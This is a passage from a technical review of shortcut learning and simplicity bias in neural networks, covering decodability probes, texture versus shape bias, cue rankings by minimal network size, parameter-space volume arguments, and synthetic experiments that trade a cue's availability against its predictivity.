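A feature may contribute more because it is simple, or it may score as simple because the network relies on it. During training, the most important features became decodable from earlier layers, which lowered their complexity scores. A ranking taken from an untrained network avoids this problem. Frequency may also play a part, since a feature that appears in more images will contribute more on average, and sky and grass are common backgrounds.

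The score is based on the assumption that each layer makes a feature as easy as possible for a linear predictor to read. If a layer instead prepares information for later processing, the score overstates the feature's complexity. The researchers accept that networks violate this assumption early in training. This violation weakens their finding that important features were not especially simple after the first pass through the data.

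### Decodable cues that a network does not use

Decodability and choice can be compared directly in networks trained on photographs. *ImageNet-trained CNNs are biased towards texture* introduced the images described earlier, which combine one object's shape with another's texture, and found that image networks, unlike people, mostly classified them by texture. In *The Origins and Prevalence of Texture Bias in Convolutional Neural Networks*, Hermann, Chen and Kornblith (2019) gave the same images to networks trained on ImageNet, then fitted decoders for shape and texture to the last convolutional layer. Chance accuracy for the decoders was 6.25%.

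| Network | Shape decoded | Texture decoded | Answers matching shape | Answers matching texture |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AlexNet | 77.9% | 65.6% | 19.3% | 32.1% |
| ResNet-50 | 66.2% | 80.9% | 16.3% | 41.1% |

In AlexNet, shape was easier to decode than texture, but the network classified images by texture more often. Shape became harder to decode in the layers after the last convolutional layer, so AlexNet seems to lose shape information before it produces its output. In ResNet-50, the cue that was easier to decode was also the one the network used more often.

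This result is a reason not to infer a trained network's preference from a single layer. It does not refute the ranking from untrained networks, because nobody controlled how well shape and texture predicted ImageNet labels, and some of the test images do not show both cues clearly.

The same study found that ordinary changes to the training images could reverse the preference. When a standard ResNet-50's answer matched either cue, it matched shape 19.5% of the time. This rose to 62.2% after longer training on images with distorted colours, blur, noise and less severe cropping. The untrained ResNet-50 is the same in both cases, so its decodability scores cannot explain the change. The altered images probably made texture and colour less reliable guides to the label, and shape more reliable. Decodability from an untrained network can forecast the choice between equally predictive cues, but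 when the cues differ in predictivity, the forecast also needs a separate measure of that difference.

Networks that represent a cue more strongly often rely on it more. *Connecting metrics for shape-texture knowledge in computer vision* (2023) compared more than 600 image models. Models with higher ImageNet accuracy had a stronger shape bias both in their outputs and in the layer just before the output. This is only partial support, because higher accuracy could raise both measures without one causing the other.

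The conflict test is also only one way to define cue use. Burgert, Stoll and colleagues (2025) argue in *ImageNet-trained CNNs are not biased towards texture* that a network may favour a cue in a conflict because the cue is more prominent in the image. They removed one kind of information at a time and measured how much accuracy remained. A standard ResNet-50 kept 80% of its original accuracy when they smoothed away texture, but only 28% when they destroyed local shape by cutting the images into a six-by-six grid and shuffling the pieces.

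The two manipulations were not equally strong, however. By the study's measures, smoothing left about half of the texture, while shuffling left less than a fifth of the shape information. The comparison therefore probably exaggerates the network's reliance on shape relative to texture. It still shows that the answer to which cue a network uses can depend on whether the test sets cues against each other or removes them.

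Changing the activations themselves gives a more direct test. Huang and Chang (2025), in *Causality ≠ Decodability, and Vice Versa*, trained a vision transformer to count up to ten objects. A vision transformer divides an image into patches, keeps a list of activations for each, and gathers the information for its answer in an extra list called the CLS token. The researchers copied activations from the network's run on one image into its run on another and checked whether the answer changed, a method known as activation patching.

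Decodability did not match the effect of copying. In the middle layers, decoders recovered the count poorly from patches that contained objects, but copying those patches could change the answer. In the final layers, decoders read the count from the same patches with over 90% accuracy, but copying them had no effect. By the middle layers, decoders could also read the count from the CLS token with about 90% accuracy, although copying the token changed the answer only in layers near the end.

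This was one model on a simple task. The result for the final layers also partly reflects the network's design, because it classifies from the CLS token and has few or no steps left in which the patches could affect that token. But a decoder applied to those patches would still suggest that the network was using them. *Inference Dynamics* (2026), a study of visual cues in image classifiers, describes mismatches of both kinds as a conclusion emerging from several studies.

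The way a researcher fits the decoder can add to the problem. *Pretty Linear Liars* (2026) starts from the fact that, in a finite sample, even a direction that the network does not use will have a small chance covariance with the cue. When activations vary independently, the least-squares weight on one of them is

$$w = \frac{\mathrm{cov}(h,z)}{\mathrm{var}(h)+\lambda}$$

where $\lambda$ is a penalty on large weights. Suppose a useful activation has a covariance of 0.5 with the cue and a variance of 1, while an unused one has a chance covariance of 0.001 and a variance of 0.0001. Without a penalty, their weights are 0.5 and 10, so the decoder's direction points mostly towards the unused activation. A penalty of 0.01 changes the weights to about 0.5 and 0.1. Hermann and Lampinen included such penalties among the settings they tried, but chose between them by accuracy, which does not test whether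 the network uses the direction the decoder found.

Language models show a similar gap. In *Decodability is Not Causality*, Tiwari, Davis and colleagues (2026) took a linear decoder that distinguishes true from false statements and split its direction into smaller features. The features that best matched the decoder's weights were not necessarily the ones that affected the model's behaviour. When the researchers combined the decoder with statistics on how active each feature was, they found substantially more of the features that did affect it. Decoders can therefore help locate candidate features, but the researchers still had to switch features off to find out which ones affected behaviour.

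*Decoding Task Progress from VLA Representations* (2026), a study of models that control robots, distinguishes weak decodability, strong decodability and steerability, which helps to interpret the Trifeature result. A cue is weakly decodable if a decoder works on new data like the data it was fitted on, and strongly decodable if the same decoder still works after the experimenter changes the relevant part of the input. Steerability requires that the model use the signal in its decisions. Hermann and Lampinen ruled out some false readings by fitting decoders on images with independent cues, but they did not test steerability in the image networks.

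Some researchers have tried to measure what a network will learn quickly instead of what a decoder can read. Lim, Kim and Moon (2026), in *Shortcut Features as Top Eigenfunctions of NTK*, use the neural tangent kernel, a table $K$ that records, for each pair of inputs, how much a small training step on one changes the output for the other. If $g$ is the list of labels that a cue assigns, their score for the cue's availability is

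$$A(K,g) = \frac{g^\top K g}{\lVert g\rVert^2\,\lVert K\rVert_F}$$

where $\lVert K\rVert_F$ is the overall size of the table. The score is high when a training step on one image also moves the output the right way for other images that share its label. In the idealised case of an extremely wide network, labels that align with the largest components of $K$ are learned fastest.

Lim and colleagues tested the availability score on photographs of birds, where the background usually matched the type of bird, and on photographs of faces, where the task was to recognise blond hair. On both, the shortcut labels scored higher than the true ones. But they had found the shortcut labels by inspecting the network's own predictions, so the comparison is not an independent test of whether the score predicts the network's choice. The network had also been trained on other images, which may have made some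 cues easier to learn. Their test on handwritten digits avoids the first problem because they chose the shortcut themselves, a small patch in the corner of the image. The patch's score rose as they enlarged it from one pixel to seven by seven.

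## Colour, shape, scale and orientation ranked by the smallest network that learns them

Cues can be ranked by their decodability in an untrained network, but once colour scores 100%, this method cannot measure how much easier colour is than shape. Scimeca and colleagues instead measured each cue by the size of the smallest network that learned to classify images by it. They also proposed an explanation for why networks adopt the cues that smaller networks can learn, and tested parts of it.

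### The card-sorting design

The experiment adapts the Wisconsin Card Sorting Test, which psychologists use to measure how flexibly people switch between rules for sorting cards. The version for neural networks also uses pictures that can be sorted in several ways, but it does not test flexibility.

Suppose images vary in $K$ properties, each with $L$ possible values numbered from 1 to $L$. With two properties, such as colour and shape, the possible images form a square grid with a row for each colour and a column for each shape. The diagonal training set contains only the images on the grid's diagonal, where colour 1 goes with shape 1, colour 2 with shape 2 and so on, and the label is the shared number. Since every property has $L$ values, a network has the same number of classes to learn whichever cue it uses.

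The test images cover the whole grid. Scimeca and colleagues score the network once for each cue and call the result the unbiased accuracy for that cue:

$$A_k = \operatorname{mean}_{v}\; P\big(f(x_v) = v_k\big)$$

Here $f$ is the network, $v$ is one combination of values for the $K$ cues, $x_v$ is an image with those values, and $v_k$ is its value for cue $k$. The mean covers all $L^K$ combinations, each with equal weight.

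For example, a network might train on red triangles (labelled 1), green squares (2) and blue ellipses (3). If it uses only colour, it will label every red shape in the full grid 1, every green shape 2 and every blue shape 3.

| | Triangle (1) | Square (2) | Ellipse (3) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Red (1) | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Green (2) | 2 | 2 | 2 |
| Blue (3) | 3 | 3 | 3 |

With three colours and three shapes, a network that relies entirely on colour matches the colour labels on all nine combinations, so its unbiased accuracy for colour is 100%. It matches the shape labels only on the three combinations where the two labels agree, so its accuracy for shape is 33.3%. With four cues, it still matches the shape labels on a third of the combinations, 27 of 81. In general, a network that relies entirely on one cue scores $1/L$ on every other cue, where $L$ is the number of values each cue takes.

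A network can therefore score 33.3% for shape without having learned anything about shape. With two cues and three classes, the network's prediction for an image off the diagonal can match at most one of the image's two labels, so the two accuracies can't add up to more than 133.3%.

Scimeca and colleagues used two image collections. DSprites consists of simple shapes on a black background, and they added four colours to it, giving nearly three million images of 64 by 64 pixels. The cues were colour, shape, scale (the size of the object) and orientation, each with three values, and the object's position varied at random. A square looks the same after a 90-degree turn, so they gave such views the same orientation label. UTKFace contains 33,488 face photographs labelled by age, gender and ethnicity, and each of these cues had two values.

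### Which cues the networks adopted

The researchers trained a plain feed-forward network with five hidden layers, a 20-layer convolutional network (ResNet20) and a small vision transformer, each ten times from different random weights. On DSprites, the unbiased accuracy for colour was close to 100% in all three. The feed-forward network and the transformer scored about 33.3% on the other cues, as a network that used only colour would. ResNet20 also picked up some scale, shape and orientation, in that order.

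When colour is available, only one of the three networks gives any information about the order of the other cues. When the researchers repeated the experiment without colour, scale was dominant in all three networks, followed by shape and then orientation. The claim that all four cues have a stable order depends more on this second experiment than on the first.

On the face photographs, no cue dominated to the same degree, but all three networks relied most on ethnicity, then gender, then age. The feed-forward network varied more between runs, though the order stayed the same. When ethnicity was removed from the comparison, gender ranked first.

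Scimeca and colleagues conclude that the order reflects a property that depends "solely on the nature of the cues" and not on the architecture. They suggest that this property is the cue's complexity.

### The smallest network that memorises a cue

The ranking is based on the Kolmogorov complexity of a cue, the length of the shortest program that reproduces its labels with few errors. To make this computable, "any program" is replaced with "any ResNet20", and program length with the network's number of parameters (its adjustable weights and constants). Versions of ResNet20 with different numbers of channels, the parallel filters in each layer, were trained on the full grid of images labelled by a single cue. The cue's complexity is the parameter count of the smallest version that gets fewer than 1% of the training labels wrong.

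The smallest version of ResNet20 that memorised colour had 1,200 parameters, compared with 4,600 for scale and 17,600 for shape. No version tested memorised orientation, so its complexity is above 273,000 parameters. The networks adopted the cues in the same order, which would happen by chance one time in 24. Although the parameter counts come only from ResNet20, the feed-forward network and the transformer, which process images quite differently, also adopted scale, shape and orientation in this order.

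The published network sizes are coarse estimates. The standard ResNet20 has roughly 1,200 parameters if its first layers have one channel, 4,500 with two, 17,400 with four and 272,000 with sixteen. The published sizes fit these counts, which suggests that the researchers tried only a few widths. If so, colour succeeded in the narrowest network possible, and its true minimum within this family could be lower. The minimum for scale could lie anywhere between the one-channel and two-channel sizes. The estimates support the order of the cues but not a claim that shape is, say, four times as complex as scale.

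Parameter counts also overstate program length. At the usual 32 bits per parameter, the colour network takes 38,400 bits, while a program that compares the red, green and blue values of the object's pixels needs only a few lines. Colour is simplest by both measures, so its rank doesn't change, but the order of the cues in the middle could be different in a more compact language, and nobody has checked.

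The measure also depends on training. In the earlier experiments with constructed cues, XOR provably needs an extra layer, whatever the training method. Scimeca and colleagues have no such proof for orientation. A ResNet20 with fewer than 273,000 parameters may be able to sort by orientation, using weights that training failed to find. The parameter count therefore reflects both the network size a cue requires and how well a particular training procedure finds the solution.

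The ranking is not circular, because it comes from training on one cue at a time, but it could share a cause with the network's choice between competing cues. If orientation is hard to learn by gradient-based training, networks will need to be larger to learn it alone, and they will neglect it when colour is available. The ranking's correct prediction would then show that cues which are hard to learn alone are also neglected in competition, which is a weaker finding than that networks adopt cues with short descriptions.

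The ranking also depends on the values chosen for each cue. The dSprites dataset has six scales and 40 orientations, and the researchers selected or grouped them to get three classes. Three similar scales would probably be harder to tell apart than the smallest, the largest and one in between. The finding that scale is simpler than shape was shown only for the three scales and three shapes tested.

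Scimeca and colleagues give no parameter counts for the face cues, though they could have trained ResNet20s of different widths on each one, as they did for DSprites. They describe ethnicity as a simple cue, like colour, and suggest that the networks are using skin colour. That is plausible, but the only evidence that ethnicity is simpler than age comes from the networks' preference and from tests of the surrounding parameter space, which do not measure description length. The face experiment therefore shows that the networks prefer ethnicity, but does not test whether they prefer it because it is simpler.

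### Why simple cues might fill more of the parameter space

A network's parameter space is the set of all possible settings of its weights, with one point for each setting. Some points fit the diagonal training set, and Scimeca and colleagues divide these by the cue that the network uses. Write $\Theta_{\text{diag}}$ for all the points that fit the diagonal set, and $\Theta_{\text{colour}}$ and $\Theta_{\text{shape}}$ for those that fit the full grid under colour labels and shape labels. Any network that sorts the full grid by colour also gets the diagonal right, so

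$$\Theta_{\text{colour}} \subset \Theta_{\text{diag}}, \qquad \Theta_{\text{shape}} \subset \Theta_{\text{diag}}, \qquad \Theta_{\text{colour}} \cap \Theta_{\text{shape}} = \emptyset$$

The last part holds because no network can answer both 1 and 2 for a red square. The diagonal data do not favour either region, but if the colour region is far larger, a procedure that ends somewhere in $\Theta_{\text{diag}}$ without regard to cues will usually end in the colour region.

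To explain why the colour region should be larger, they borrow a result from *Deep learning generalizes because the parameter-function map is biased towards simple functions*. If one picks a network's weights at random, the probability $P(f)$ that it computes the function $f$ satisfies approximately

$$P(f) \lesssim 2^{-a\tilde{K}(f)+b}$$

where $\tilde{K}(f)$ is an estimate of the function's Kolmogorov complexity, and $a > 0$ and $b$ are constants that do not depend on $f$. If $a = 1$, a function whose description is ten bits longer has a ceiling 1,024 times lower. That study drew $10^8$ random settings of a small network with seven inputs and two hidden layers of 40 units, and found that its most frequent functions were simple ones. The pattern looked similar under several measures of complexity.

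The inequality gives an upper bound on a function's probability, so it implies that complex functions are rare but not that every simple function is common. *Neural networks are a priori biased towards Boolean functions with low entropy* (2019) points out two more limitations. The result explains why a biased network should be biased towards simplicity, but not why networks are biased at all. The bound also depends mainly on the function and only weakly on the network, so it can't explain differences between architectures.

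The parameter counts can't directly stand in for $\tilde{K}$ either. Shape needed 13,000 more parameters than scale. If each parameter counted as one bit and $a$ were close to 1, the ceiling for shape-based functions would be lower by a factor of about $2^{13{,}000}$, and a network would almost never use shape when scale was available, but ResNet20 picked up some of both.

*Revisiting the Volume Hypothesis* (2026) supports the direction of the argument. The volume hypothesis holds that networks generalise well because good solutions occupy a large volume of parameter space, and the study attributes this large volume to simplicity bias. If random guessing finds a suitable function with probability $p$, it takes $1/p$ guesses on average, which is practical only if the function is common enough.

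Training does not guess at random, though, and an explanation based on speed would predict the same choice. *Feature selection of neural networks is skewed towards the less abstract cue* proposes that two cues which both predict the label create two equally good solutions, and that the network ends at whichever one it can reach in fewer passes through the data. On this account, the size of the regions doesn't matter. One could test the two explanations by drawing random weights, keeping only the networks that fit the diagonal set, and checking which cue they use. The volume explanation predicts that most would use colour, while the speed explanation makes no prediction because no training takes place. For images, random draws would almost never fit the data, so this test is realistic only for very small problems.

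### Basins and paths

Scimeca and colleagues looked for indirect signs of volume. Training on the diagonal set rarely produces networks that rely on the neglected cues, so they trained ResNet20 on the full grid labelled by one cue. They then added a random vector $v$ to the weights, retrained the network for 50 passes through the data, and checked which cue it used. They used the length of $v$ at which the network stopped returning to its original cue to measure the size of that cue's basin of attraction, the region of starting points from which training leads to that cue.

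Colour-based networks returned to colour even after large perturbations. Networks based on the other cues gradually switched to colour as the perturbation grew. The table compares the resulting order with the other rankings for DSprites.

| Cue | Parameters of smallest network | Rank in adoption by ResNet20 | Rank in basin size |
|---|---|---|---|
| Colour | 1,200 | 1 | 1 |
| Scale | 4,600 | 2 | 3 |
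| Shape | 17,600 | 3 | 2 |
| Orientation | over 273,000 | 4 | 4 |

The basin for shape is wider than the basin for scale, although scale needs fewer parameters and ResNet20 adopts it more readily. Scimeca and colleagues write that basin sizes largely follow the order of adoption, which is fair, since the two orders agree on five of the six pairs of cues. But a random order of four cues would agree on at least five pairs one time in six. The one disagreement also conflicts with the proposed explanation, which is that simple cues have larger volumes and that larger volumes lead to adoption. For scale and shape, complexity predicts adoption correctly but basin size does not. Either the basin measurement is a poor guide to volume or volume does not explain this part of the order.

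The measurement is doubtful because the wide basin for colour partly reflects the same preference it is supposed to explain. A network moved far from its solution is close to one with random weights, and the main experiment had already shown that networks starting from random weights learn colour.

A basin's radius is also a poor guide to its volume. In a space with 273,000 dimensions, a ball with a radius 1% larger has a volume about $10^{1180}$ times larger, so tiny errors in the radius would outweigh any real difference in volume. Real basins are also not balls. Distances between weights can mislead too, because ResNet20 rescales each filter's output to a standard range. Multiplying a filter's weights by ten therefore leaves the network's function unchanged but makes a perturbation of the same length ten times smaller relative to those weights.

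Scherlis and Belrose (2025), in *Estimating the Probability of Sampling a Trained Neural Network at Random*, take a more direct approach. They estimate the volume of the region around a trained network in which its behaviour stays similar, and interpret the negative logarithm of that volume as the network's information content. An existing fast method often gives only a lower bound, which they improve by sampling along directions chosen using the gradients that common optimisers already store. Networks that had overfitted their data had smaller volumes, as would be expected if they had learned more complex functions. Applying the estimator to networks trained on colour, scale, shape and orientation would show whether the order of scale and shape in the basin test arose only from using distances.

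The second sign of volume comes from paths. It is often possible to connect two solutions by a curve along which the training error stays close to zero. Scimeca and colleagues joined a colour-based network $\theta_1$ to an orientation-based network $\theta_2$ with

$$\phi(t) = (1-t)^2\theta_1 + 2t(1-t)\theta_c + t^2\theta_2, \qquad 0 \le t \le 1$$

where the control point $\theta_c$ bends the curve so that it stays in $\Theta_{\text{diag}}$. Every network along the curve fits the diagonal set, but the cue must change somewhere between the ends. The change was abrupt, and networks used colour for most of the way, until close to the orientation end. On the path from ethnicity to gender, the ethnicity part was longer.

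Each of the two paths is a single line through a vast space, so the share of the path on which the network uses the preferred cue is weak evidence about the volume of that cue's basin. The DSprites path also connects the top and bottom of the ranking. A path between scale and shape would have been more informative, because the basins and the parameter counts rank those two cues differently.

The researchers also measured how steeply the error rises around each solution, since flat surroundings are often taken as a sign of large volume. Colour-based solutions had flatter surroundings than orientation-based ones. For faces, however, the surroundings tended to be steeper for gender solutions than for age solutions, although the networks relied more on gender. The ranking of the three face cues by basin size matched their order of adoption, but after 50 passes the retrained networks had not settled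 clearly on any cue.

### The same cues in a different architecture

The three networks in the card-sorting experiment are less varied than they look. Each unit in a network applies a non-linear activation function to its weighted sum. The feed-forward network uses the most common one, ReLU, which replaces negative values with zero. Standard versions of ResNet20 also use ReLU, and vision transformers normally use GELU, a smoothed version of it. Teney, Nicolicioiu and colleagues (2024) argue in *Neural Redshift* that the bias towards simple functions comes largely from components such as activation functions.

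In one study, researchers gave networks random weights, computed their outputs over a grid of inputs, and measured the complexity of the resulting functions by their wave frequencies, by the order of the polynomials needed to approximate them, and by Lempel-Ziv compression. Nearly all the ReLU networks computed simple functions, regardless of depth or weight size. With tanh, Gaussian or sine activations, complexity rose sharply with both. Residual connections, which let a signal skip a layer and are used in both ResNet20 and transformers, lowered complexity.

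A weight-shuffling experiment partly supports the volume explanation. When Teney and colleagues trained ReLU networks on a detailed image and then shuffled the weights within each layer, the networks went back to computing simple functions. Complex functions apparently required a precise arrangement of the weights, as expected if they occupy little of the parameter space. But networks with tanh and similar activations kept some of their complexity after shuffling, so which functions fill the parameter space depends on the architecture.

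The choice of cue changed with the architecture as well. Each image in the test consisted of a handwritten digit next to a column of uniform grey pixels, whose brightness served as the "colour". The task was to predict a number between 0 and 1 that rose with both the digit's value and the brightness. The label is a linear function of brightness, while reading the digit requires a more complex one. Teney and colleagues trained small two-layer networks on this data, changing the activation function $\varphi$ and a constant $\alpha$ that multiplies its input:

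$$x \leftarrow \varphi(\alpha(Wx + b))$$

A larger $\alpha$ acts like larger weights, and it raised the complexity of untrained networks with tanh, Gaussian and sine activations. Networks with a small $\alpha$ learned brightness more easily, and those with an intermediate $\alpha$ learned the digit more easily. Accuracy on the digit fell again when $\alpha$ was larger still.

The researchers had replaced the brightness with a random value in 3% of the training images, so it predicted the label less reliably than the digit did. This slightly favours the digit, but it can't explain the shift, because the training data were the same for every $\alpha$. "Accuracy" here is 1 minus the average error, and Teney and colleagues treat 0.5 as chance. But a network that copied the brightness exactly would score about 0.63 on the digit test, because two unrelated values between 0 and 1 are often fairly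 close. Modest scores on the digit test are therefore weaker evidence that a network uses the digit than they seem.

This result counts against the claim that the order of adoption depends only on the cues, because some networks learned the digit better even though brightness was always the simpler cue. Teney and colleagues suggest that each architecture has a preferred level of complexity and best learns the functions closest to it. For ReLU networks that level is low, so they learn the simplest cue best. Predicting which cue other networks will choose requires knowing both the complexity of the cues and the architecture's preferred level.

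The complexity ranking may itself change with the architecture, because the smallest network that can compute a cue depends on its activation function. Parity shows this clearly. If $s$ is the number of 1s among $d$ bits, then

$$\frac{1-\cos(\pi s)}{2}$$

is their parity. A single cosine unit can therefore compute the parity of any number of bits, while the usual construction with one layer of ReLU units needs about one unit per bit. Trained networks show a similar difference. On three tasks in modular arithmetic, which have repeating patterns like parity, a ReLU network in the study learned only the one with the slowest variation, and some networks with other activations learned all three when $\alpha$ was set well. Parameter counts from ResNet20 are thus a ranking for ResNet20 and networks like it.

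Teney, Jiang and colleagues (2025), in *Do We Always Need the Simplicity Bias?*, designed activation functions to favour a chosen cue. They used the collages of handwritten digits and photographs described earlier, this time with all ten classes of each. An ordinary ReLU network relied entirely on the digit and scored no better than chance (10%) when only the photograph predicted the label. They then repeatedly trained small networks and adjusted the shape of the activation function after each run, using validation images on which only one cue was informative. One of the resulting functions led new networks to favour the digit, and another the photograph.

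The researchers fitted the activation functions knowing which cue they wanted the networks to use, so this doesn't show that any architecture in ordinary use would prefer photographs. With enough training, the networks went back to relying mainly on the digit, and even their best scores on the photographs were lower than those of a network trained on photographs alone. A cue's simplicity still seems to matter when the architecture favours its rival, but the outcome then also depends on the length of training.

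The order in which a network sees its data can also change which cue it uses, even when the architecture and the cues stay the same. *Early Cue Precision Shapes Visual Shortcut Learning in Controlled Cue-Manipulation Benchmarks* (2026) describes networks trained to recognise shape in images where texture usually matched the shape. When texture and shape conflicted, a small convolutional network answered by texture 87.9% of the time. Starting its training with random textures reduced this to 10.2%. This does not contradict the parameter counts, because the new schedule made texture a worse predictor early in training. But it shows that a complexity ranking can predict the choice only if the cues are equally predictive throughout training, as they are in the diagonal set.

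Larger models also differ in how strongly they favour simple functions, by one measure. *A Modern Look at Simplicity Bias in Image Classification Tasks* tests CLIP models, which learn from images paired with captions. It splits images into frequency bands and measures how much a model's output changes when only one band changes. The score is the model's sensitivity to low frequencies (gradual changes across the image) divided by its sensitivity to high frequencies (fine detail). After further training on small photographs, a vision transformer scored 3.18, a 50-layer ResNet 1.59 and a 101-layer ResNet 0.57. Replacing ReLU with a smoother activation function raised the 50-layer network's score to as much as 2.42.

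These scores describe models, so they can't rank colour against shape. They are also based on image frequency, whereas in *Neural Redshift* a function has high frequencies if its output changes often between similar inputs. A rule that outputs 1 when a uniform image's brightness value is even and 0 when it is odd uses only the lowest image frequency, but it has high frequencies in the *Neural Redshift* sense because its output flips with every step in brightness.

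## Availability against predictivity in synthetic data

Decodability scores and parameter counts help forecast which of two equally predictive cues a network will adopt, but they do not measure how much easier a cue has to be before a network uses it over a more reliable one. Hermann and colleagues studied this trade-off by generating data in which they could set each cue's predictivity and availability separately.

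### Two noisy cues

Every example starts with a label $y$, either −1 or +1, and two random numbers, $z_s$ for the shortcut cue and $z_c$ for the core cue. Both numbers follow a normal distribution whose mean depends on the label:

$$(z_s, z_c)\mid y \;\sim\; \mathcal{N}\left(\begin{bmatrix} y\mu_s \\ y\mu_c\end{bmatrix}, \begin{bmatrix} 1 & \sigma_{sc} \\ \sigma_{sc} & 1\end{bmatrix}\right)$$

The constant $\sigma_{sc}$ is the correlation between the cues within a class, which was 0.6 in the main experiments. An example with an unusually high shortcut value for its class therefore tends to have a high core value too.

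A classifier that sees only one of the two numbers does best by guessing its sign. The cue's predictivity is the probability that this guess is right, and it depends only on the class mean:

$$\rho_i = \Pr\left(\operatorname{sign}(z_i)=y\right) = \Phi(\mu_i)$$

Here $\Phi(\mu)$ is the share of a standard normal distribution that lies below $\mu$. A mean of 0 gives a predictivity of 50%, and a mean of 1.28 gives 90%. Hermann and colleagues fixed the core cue's predictivity at 90% and varied the shortcut's between 50% and 90%.

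The network does not see $z_s$ and $z_c$ directly. The researchers multiply each by a random direction $w_i$ of length 1 in a 100-dimensional space and by a constant $\alpha_i$, its amplification, then add the results:

$$x = \alpha_s w_s z_s + \alpha_c w_c z_c$$

If $\alpha_s$ is 64 and $\alpha_c$ is 1, a change of one unit in the shortcut moves the input 64 times as far as the same change in the core cue. The amplification adds no information, because a classifier can cancel it by giving the shortcut a weight 64 times smaller. Amplification represents both larger values and repetition. Copying a value into $n$ input positions makes its vector $\sqrt{n}$ times longer, so a ratio of 64 corresponds to 4,096 copies.

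Hermann and colleagues also varied how deeply a cue is buried in the input, which they call nesting. A cue with nesting $\eta$ passes through a random network of $\eta$ layers before it reaches the input. Each layer mixes the numbers and squashes them with tanh, and a learner has to undo all the layers to recover the cue.

### Reliance beyond the optimum

Since both cues are noisy, a good classifier should use the shortcut to some extent. The Bayes-optimal classifier, the one with the lowest possible error, is here a weighted sum of the two cues, with weights proportional to

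$$\mu_s - \sigma_{sc}\,\mu_c \quad\text{and}\quad \mu_c - \sigma_{sc}\,\mu_s$$

for the shortcut and the core cue. With predictivities of 85% and 90%, the class means are 1.04 and 1.28, which gives weights of about 0.27 and 0.66. This classifier is right 90.7% of the time, barely more than the 90% that the core cue achieves alone.

To measure what a trained network does, Hermann and colleagues test it on 900 points that evenly cover the possible combinations of the two cues. If $\hat{y}_i$ is 1 when the network assigns point $i$ to the positive class and 0 otherwise, its reliance on the shortcut is

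$$\text{reliance} = \frac{2}{n}\left(\left|\sum_i \hat{y}_i \operatorname{sign}(z_{s,i})\right| - \left|\sum_i \hat{y}_i \operatorname{sign}(z_{c,i})\right|\right)$$

Shortcut reliance is 1 for a network that uses only the shortcut, −1 for one that uses only the core cue, and 0 for one that uses them equally. Shortcut bias is the network's reliance minus the optimal classifier's.

A network with a positive shortcut bias relies on the shortcut more than the optimal classifier does, but it may still rely more on the core cue. For example, when the shortcut is 85% predictive and the core cue is 90% predictive, the optimal classifier has a reliance of about −0.67. A network with a shortcut bias of 0.5 would then have a reliance of about −0.17 and still lean slightly towards the core cue. When the cues are equally predictive, the optimal reliance is 0, so any positive bias means that the network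 favours the shortcut.

Li and colleagues compute a shortcut bias from the network's performance on inputs where the cues conflict, without subtracting an optimal classifier's reliance on the shortcut. Their core cue determines the label exactly, so an optimal classifier can ignore the shortcut. With noisy cues, computing the score this way would count some justified use of the shortcut as error.

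### What the networks did

Hermann and colleagues trained their standard network, which had eight layers of 128 ReLU units, on 3,200 examples for 100 passes through the data and averaged the results over ten runs. When both cues had a predictivity of 90%, the network relied more on the amplified one. With enough amplification, it had a shortcut bias even when the shortcut was the less predictive cue. In one network whose decision boundary they plot, the bias was 0.53. The pattern also appeared when they changed the correlation between the cues to 0.4 or 0.8.

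They describe this as a preference for the less predictive cue. That may be right at the highest amplifications, but a map of shortcut bias can't establish it alone, because the bias measures only how far a network's reliance on the amplified cue exceeds the optimum. The map can support the finding that networks give that cue too much weight.

Hermann and colleagues found that deeper networks had a larger bias when they varied only network size, holding the amplification ratio $\alpha_s/\alpha_c$ at 64 and shortcut predictivity at 85%. In networks of depth 2, with a ratio of 32 and equal predictivity, ReLU and tanh units produced a larger bias than linear units, which pass on their weighted sum unchanged. With a single hidden layer, linear networks stayed close to the optimal classifier, while ReLU networks were biased.

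In these experiments one weighted sum can read either cue, so the two are equally simple by several earlier measures. Neither needs the extra layer that XOR needs, both need the same number of linear pieces, and the programs that compute their signs are about equally long. The networks still favoured one cue, so a network's preference for a cue isn't always a preference for a simpler rule.

The nesting experiment comes closer to the usual idea of complexity. Hermann and colleagues gave both cues the same amplification, 0.1, but kept the shortcut at a nesting of 0 and passed the core cue through additional random layers. Averaged over three runs, networks favoured the shallower cue. For this experiment they fitted the optimal classifier to $z_s$ and $z_c$ directly, because a weighted sum of the inputs cannot recover a nested cue. Part of the measured bias therefore reflects the difficulty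 of undoing the random layers, which nesting is meant to capture.

### Why amplification might matter

To explain the results, Hermann and colleagues analysed an infinitely wide network with one hidden layer. In this idealised case, the neural tangent kernel $k(x,x')$, which Lim and colleagues use in their availability score, stays fixed during training.

For a linear network, the kernel is the dot product of the two inputs. Because the directions $w_s$ and $w_c$ are almost perpendicular,

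$$k(x,x') \approx \alpha_s^2\, z_s z_s' + \alpha_c^2\, z_c z_c'$$

With an amplification ratio of 64, the shortcut term has 4,096 times the weight of the core term. A training step on one example therefore mainly changes the output for examples with large shortcut values. The kernel of a ReLU network also depends on the angle between the two inputs through a more complicated function, which the researchers replace with a quadratic one.

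The next step is to find the kernel's eigenfunctions. An eigenfunction is a pattern of outputs whose shape the kernel leaves unchanged, and its eigenvalue gives the speed at which training learns it. To find them, Hermann and colleagues let the spread of each class shrink towards zero, so that all positive examples sit at the point $m = (\alpha_s\mu_s, \alpha_c\mu_c)$ and all negative ones at $-m$. The linear kernel then has a single eigenfunction, the position of an input along the line through the two class centres. The ReLU kernel has this one and another, which takes the same value at $x$ and $-x$:

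$$\phi_1(x) = \frac{\lVert x\rVert}{\lVert m\rVert}\cdot\frac{1+\cos^2\theta}{2}, \qquad \phi_2(x) = \frac{\langle x, m\rangle}{\lVert m\rVert^2}$$

Here $\theta$ is the angle between $x$ and $m$. The network's output is an equal mixture of the two functions.

Hermann and colleagues then multiply the amplification of one cue by a factor $b_i$ close to 1 and compare the shape of the new output with that of the old one, using an alignment score $\gamma$ that equals 1 when the shapes are the same. They measure the effect of $b_i$ on $\gamma$ by $\zeta_i$, a derivative of $\gamma$ with respect to $b_i$ at $b_i = 1$, and treat the network as relying more on the cue whose factor has the stronger effect.

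For the linear network, changing an amplification multiplies the single eigenfunction by a constant. Constant factors don't affect the score, so $\gamma$ stays at 1 and every derivative is zero for both cues. In this sense, linear networks have no availability bias.

For the ReLU network, a change in amplification alters the mixture of the two functions. The first eight derivatives are still the same for both cues. The ninth differs:

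$$|\zeta_s| - |\zeta_c| = \frac{5670}{\lVert m\rVert^{18}}\,(\alpha_s\alpha_c\mu_s\mu_c)^8\,(\alpha_s^2\mu_s^2 - \alpha_c^2\mu_c^2)$$

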